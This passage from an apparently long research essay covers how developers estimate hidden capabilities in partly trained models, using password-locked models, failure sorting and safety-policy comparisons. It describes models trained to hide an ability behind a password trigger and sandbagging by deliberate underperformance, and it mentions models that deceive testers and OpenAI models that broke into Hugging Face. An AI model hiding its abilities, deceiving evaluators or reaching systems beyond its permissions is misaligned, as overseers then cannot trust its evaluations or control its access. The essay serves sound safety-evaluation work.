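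The estimate is too low if both methods tend to solve the same easy tasks, because the overlap makes each method look more thorough than it is. Duan found that post-training runs by different groups, using different algorithms, largely improved performance on the same rarely solved problems. Two RL runs could therefore overlap almost completely and still leave many tasks undiscovered. A scaffold and a fine-tuned copy make a better pair, but the estimate will still miss any task that is out of reach for both.

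Duan found that the gains from one existing run predicted a new run's gains better than any signal from the base model did. A short RL run on a checkpoint might similarly show which tasks a longer run would improve. However, Duan used published models, many of them trained at length, so a short run may be a weaker guide.

Repeated attempts with one method also contain information about what is missing. If many tasks succeeded exactly once, there are probably others that narrowly failed to appear. Let n₁ be the number of tasks solved once, n₂ the number solved twice, and so on. If successes on each task arrive at random at a steady rate, the expected number of new tasks solved by an equal number of further attempts is

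n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

If 12 tasks have been solved once, six twice, three of them three times and one four times, the estimate is 12 − 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 new tasks. The formula fails when the tester extrapolates to many more attempts. For ten times as many further attempts, the four terms are multiplied by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the estimate becomes −7,480.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version that avoids such results. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked nine chat models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases. The tuned version of Llama-3-70B named 1,777 recognised diseases, and they estimated that it could name 7,564. They say that models typically express 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but their results for theorems and diseases range from 19% to 100%, and 21 of the 36 estimates are above 50%. The method seems too unstable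 to set a safety threshold, though a large number of tasks solved only once is still a good reason to keep sampling.

### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

A tester can check an elicitation method directly by hiding a known ability in a model. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password. The share recovered is

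(score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password).

If a password-locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and elicitation raises the score without the password to 42%, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The team locked models on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU questions. Few-shot prompting did not help, and only prompts very close to the real password raised the scores. SFT worked much better. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability, while MMLU needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

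The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from the weaker model Llama-7B, they did better than Llama-7B but stayed below their own full ability, however many examples they received. This is a concern for hazard tests because a developer may not have expert answers to train on.

For RL, the team had the model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the 64 best, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism when the model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It recovered less in mathematics, where the model was imitating another model that rarely found a solution. When the model imitated random text, RL recovered nothing because there were no good answers to reward.

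Planted abilities differ from natural ones in several ways. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform well with the password, so the hidden skill was probably easier to elicit than a natural one would be. A password is also a very simple trigger. In a toy experiment, models that had learned the password lock during their original training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned it by fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces inside a model, which an automated investigator could use to work out the purpose of the training.

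Locked models can also be harder to elicit than ordinary base models. Few-shot prompting recovered nothing from the locked models, but it brings out a great deal in ordinary base models, whose main problem is often an unfamiliar format. So a developer can't divide a checkpoint's score by the share recovered in a planted test and treat the result as its true ability. Planted tests are also limited to abilities that the developer already knows how to produce in that model.

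The test is more useful for rejecting weak methods. If a tuning recipe can't recover an ability that the developer has just hidden in a copy of the checkpoint, the developer has little reason to trust it to find one that arose naturally.

### Sorting the failures

Testers can also estimate the remainder by reading the failed attempts. In its guidelines for capability elicitation, METR (2024) recommends basic fine-tuning first and then sorting the remaining failures into three groups:

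- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small amount of training or a software fix would remove them on almost any task. Examples are refusals, badly formatted commands, and submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but checking less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

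The tester works on spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs using a set of practice tasks. On the final test, they may correct a spurious failure by repairing it and continuing, running the task again, or counting it as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The tester can either correct tradeoffs on the final test as if they were spurious, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain as real failures. METR lists two signs of a spurious failure: it keeps recurring in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it.

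The ASAP results allow a rough check of this idea. Many attempts ended with no patch, often after repetitive searching, and METR would usually call such failures spurious. The table shows two base models' scores on SWE-bench Verified under different treatments of those attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Treatment of attempts with no patch | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 34 | 38 |
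| Assume they would succeed as often as the other patches | 44 | 58 |
| Count them as successes | 57 | 72 |
| Finished model's actual score in SWE-agent | 49 | 74 |

Correctly sorting the failures indicates that MiMo had much more to gain, which the two raw scores did not show. The corrected range contains the finished Qwen model's score and ends just below MiMo's. But this comparison covers only two models, and Qwen's published score of 69.2% is well outside its range.

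METR had not run a full evaluation by these guidelines when it published them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. It recommends trying the procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 and suggests password-locked models as a further check. In its collection of evaluation resources, METR also warns that sorting real failures from spurious ones takes a lot of labour. Labelling a spurious failure as real makes the estimate too low, and the opposite mistake makes it too high. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in to clear refusals and software faults when the aim is to find an upper limit, but notes that this is practical for a few tasks, not hundreds.

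### An illustrative example: 300 failures

Suppose a checkpoint attempts one hazardous task 300 times, using a text-completion scaffold, and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. After n attempts with no successes, this 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n.

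The bound applies only to this task and this elicitation method. It is invalid if the attempts share a hidden fault, such as a scaffold that discards every correct command.

To estimate the new checkpoint's success rate after full post-training, the developer uses results from two earlier models. In this invented example, both had a 2% success rate on similar tasks with the same scaffold. Full post-training of the same checkpoints raised model A to 6% and model B to 40%. It is safer to multiply the new checkpoint's odds of success, p/(1 − p), than its 1% success rate, because multiplying success rates can give answers above 100% for higher scores. Model A's odds rose by a factor of 3.1 and model B's by a factor of 33.

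| What the estimate includes | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 failures with the scaffold | 1% |
| The same, with model A's gain | 3% |
| The same, with model B's gain | 25% |
| Model B's gain, allowing for error in its starting score | 47% |

The last row assumes that model B's 2% came from six successes in 300 attempts. Its true rate could easily have been 0.7%, in which case post-training raised its odds by a factor of about 90. The lower end of the range is zero in every row because the checkpoint may be unable to do the task at all. A result that looked like less than 1% is therefore consistent with anything from zero to about half.

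Even this range is too narrow, because two earlier models are too few to establish how large the gain could be. If the gains of those two models and the new one are equally likely to fall in any order, the new model's gain has a one-in-three chance of being the largest. The developer would need 19 earlier models to bring that chance down to 5%. Multiplying the odds also fails when an earlier model's starting score was zero, as Nemotron-Ultra's was.

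When the attempts are spread over many tasks, the bound applies to the average success rate across tasks, not to each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of tasks from performance on the wider population they represent. If a model gets one attempt at each of 300 randomly chosen tasks and fails them all, its average success rate across that population is bounded at 1%. But a model that could always do one in 200 of the population's tasks would still fail all 300 attempts 22% of the time.

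Even a low success rate per attempt can also create a substantial risk over many attempts. At 1% per attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. For a task with several stages, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each of four stages has a 1% success rate and the agent can make 100 single-stage attempts in total, its chance of finishing is about one in a million when every failure sends it back to the start, and 1.8% when it keeps its progress.

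How much a record of failures can establish also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after failing. In one example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, testers start an agent ten times at each of four stages, and it always fails. If failures erase all progress, they calculate with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't check.

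### What these estimates leave out

None of the five approaches can account for methods that nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a test team probably can't stand in for the machine-learning research community. It recommends repeating evaluations as scaffolds and post-training improve. That works while the weights are secure on the developer's servers. After a theft, a new test could reveal that the risk had grown, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

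Every approach could also give misleading results if the model deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single correct demonstration restored the performance of models built to underperform, but it might not do so for a model that developed the behaviour on its own.

The estimates can also become outdated when the training data changes. In the ASAP study, the success rate on software problems more than doubled during the stage that added agent records and longer passages. An effort curve or a run of failures from before such a change is weak evidence about the model after it, and calibration against an earlier model helps only if that model went through a similar change. A developer should repeat the tests soon after a new kind of data enters the mixture, without waiting for the next scheduled test.

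## What do safety policies require of tests made during training?

Most safety policies require quick tests during training and thorough elicitation only shortly before release. A developer could often meet its commitments at a mid-run checkpoint with a few automated benchmarks. The European Union's code of practice distinguishes these two kinds of testing most explicitly.

### Two levels of testing in the EU Code

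The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its rules on severe risks, available online in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply only to the most advanced models. The drafting chairs expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

Measure 1.2 requires these companies to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points throughout a model's life. A company chooses its own trigger points, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development, and must justify them in its safety framework. If the results warrant it, the company must test more thoroughly or start a full risk assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

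The evaluations in a full assessment must meet the standards in Appendix 3. The light ones need not.

| | Light test at a trigger point | Evaluation in a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | No set standard | At least state of the art, for example with scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning |
| Effort to match | None set | That of likely misusers, and the model's expected use |
| Time | None set | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
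| Model versions | None set | Where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Required, with some exceptions |

Appendix 3 also requires techniques that reduce the chance of a model deliberately underperforming. Its "state of the art" standard is high, since the Code defines the term as going beyond best practice.

So a company could test a checkpoint halfway through pretraining with few-shot multiple-choice questions alone. It would not have to tune a copy, build a text-completion scaffold or sample more than one answer. But it would have to take the results into account under Measure 4.2, which lets a company continue development only if the risks are acceptable and requires it to act if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. In judging whether the risks are acceptable, the company must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation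 and later gains in capability. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, which is understandable because it is hard to estimate what a light test has missed.

### Do the trigger points reach pretraining?

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins when its large pretraining run starts. The EU Code of Practice therefore covers pretraining checkpoints, but each company decides which of them to test.

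METR's example calls for a light test whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) doubles, so the gaps between tests grow as the run goes on. For a model of fixed size trained like the largest K2 model, tests would come at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 trillion tokens. Nearly half of the 17-trillion-token run would pass between the last two tests, and the last would come after mid-training had begun.

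Much can change in such a gap. ASAP scores, for example, jumped during a single training stage. METR's example partly addresses this by adding other triggers, including new capabilities on benchmarks and the end of each post-training phase, but it has no trigger for a change in the pretraining data.

### When a light test affects security

The Code requires companies to protect a model's weights from theft throughout its life, but lets them phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable. A company that underestimates a checkpoint's capabilities could therefore give the weights less protection than they need.

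The Code exempts a model from its security rules if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. It counts each version of a model separately for this comparison, so comparing a raw checkpoint with a finished open model is risky. For example, if MiMo-V2.5's weights had not been released, its base version might have looked exempt because it scored well below the finished Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, even though the finished MiMo-V2.5 scored far above that Qwen model.

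The Code's definition of elicitation weighs against this reading because it refers to the capabilities that testers could likely attain from a model. The Code is also stricter about a similar comparison. To treat a new model as no riskier than an older one, a company must compare them on benchmarks that meet the Appendix 3 standards. For the security exemption, a fairer comparison would give the checkpoint and an open base model the same tuning.

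The same problem could arise under the policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. According to METR, G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model already judged to be safely below that threshold.

### What companies promise

METR compared 12 company policies in December 2025. Seven included commitments on eliciting a model's full capabilities, and nine specified when or how often the company would test. Eight included conditions for halting development. The table shows how six companies described their tests at that time.

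| Company | Tests before release | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment | Fine-tuning for the tested capability, or suitable prompts and scaffolds |
| Amazon | During training and before deployment | "Maximal capability evaluations" |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint | Tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use |
| G42 | Throughout the model's life | Prompting, fine-tuning and tools |
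| Google DeepMind | At various points, possibly including the end of pretraining | Scaffolds and other additions |
| OpenAI | On a development checkpoint, if forecasts suggest severe risk before release | The best available scaffolds and almost no refusals, with fine-tuning if it will release the weights |

Under all six policies, testers should try to draw out more capability than a model shows by default, and several policies tie the effort to what an attacker could do. The policies differ more on when to test. Only Microsoft explicitly promises tests during pretraining. Meta's policy refers to a "first checkpoint", which could come from pretraining or post-training.

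Few of the policies promise both strong elicitation and early testing. OpenAI, for example, describes its elicitation standard as an estimate of what an attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate model", which is nearly finished, though it does treat the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI divides its tests into "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, and "Deep Dives", which are more rigorous and less frequent, much like the Code's two levels.

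Some of these policies have changed since METR compared them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the earlier version and added a new set of capability levels for the company to track. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for meeting the EU Code and California's AI law, and kept its earlier policy as the foundation.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

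Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its first version, from 2023, specified using 1% of compute for elicitation, about ten times what short instruction tuning takes. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024 because specific methods can quickly become outdated, and promised instead to match the efforts of likely adversaries.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, still required the company to at least fine-tune a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. The policy was also unusually direct about pretraining. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide at once, the company would monitor any new model during pretraining and compare it with the existing one. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until the security was ready.

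The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 contains neither the minimum nor the commitment to monitor pretraining. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and a public risk report every three to six months. These reports must cover publicly deployed models and internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. They need not cover a pretraining checkpoint that nobody has put to use, although Anthropic may include one.

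This makes the voluntary policy weaker on checkpoint testing, but Anthropic also has legal obligations. It handles these in a separate compliance framework, which describes how it evaluates models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others.

### What companies have reported doing

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on partially trained snapshots and on "helpful-only" snapshots, which Anthropic trains to assist without the usual refusals. The helpful-only snapshots must come from post-training, because a base model hasn't learned to act as an assistant. The partially trained snapshots probably do too, since many tests of dangerous capabilities require a model that follows instructions. If so, the card is evidence that Anthropic tests models before training ends, but not that it tests pretraining checkpoints.

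Published comparisons also focus on finished models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checks the reported methods of eight companies against Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to biological and other weapons. Both techniques could help elicit capabilities from a base checkpoint, but the comparison doesn't show whether any company uses them that early.

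OpenAI has given the clearest public example of a training plan changing because of evidence about an unfinished model. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI tightened security and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

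It had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it published the account on August 18, its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it ran smaller training runs and evaluations. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, so the capability finding was not the only reason for the slowdown. The account describes safeguards for RL and for running the models, but does not mention any test of a pretraining checkpoint.

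### How much effort is proportionate?

The main argument for light tests is that thorough ones take too long to repeat often. If a three-month pretraining run had five trigger points, full evaluations of four weeks (20 business days) each would take 20 weeks when done one after another. Several teams could work in parallel, but each result would still apply to a checkpoint that was a month old. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days.

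Frequent testing can also lower the quality of each test. Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments to six months. Two levels of testing avoid some of this pressure, since the frequent tests don't have to be comprehensive.

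The Frontier Model Forum recommends using light tests as "leading indicators" of when a closer look is needed. A developer can track benchmark scores or how well the model predicts text, and investigate if either departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models. An unexpectedly low score can also justify more testing, because it may come from a faulty test or deliberate underperformance. Following up on low scores is good advice for base checkpoints, which often score near zero because of the test's format.

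The Forum also argues that the right time to test depends on the risk. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires a model to be widely available, so developers can test for it closer to release. Models that might act on their own, deceive their testers or attract sophisticated thieves can be dangerous earlier. The Forum acknowledges that testing during training still has technical problems that need more research.

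However, light tests may reveal less than they used to, because more of a finished model's ability now comes from compute-intensive RL. A leading indicator is useful only if it changes when the underlying risk changes. Two checkpoints can have similar scores on a few-shot test and very different scores after RL, as the OLMo-2 checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens did on arithmetic.

A thief would also have to pay for the RL, but that may not be much of an obstacle. For its security rules, the Code describes a typical non-state attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with up to €1 million to spend on an operation. If such a group spent another €1 million on training, it could buy 400,000 GPU-hours at an assumed price of €2.50 each, four times what the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took. The group probably couldn't reproduce the largest RL runs of 2026,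 but it could go well beyond a few-shot test or a short round of tuning.

Light tests are therefore a reasonable way to decide when to look more closely, but a weak basis for deciding that a checkpoint needs no protection. A developer could run light tests at every trigger point and add short tuning or RL at two or three of them. The Code allows this because it sets no upper limit on the effort put into a light test.

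Short tuning uses about 0.1% of a run's tokens each time, so compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. One percentage measures training tokens and the other inference compute, but OpenAI's estimate suggests that a company will accept a substantial increase in compute once it considers a risk serious.
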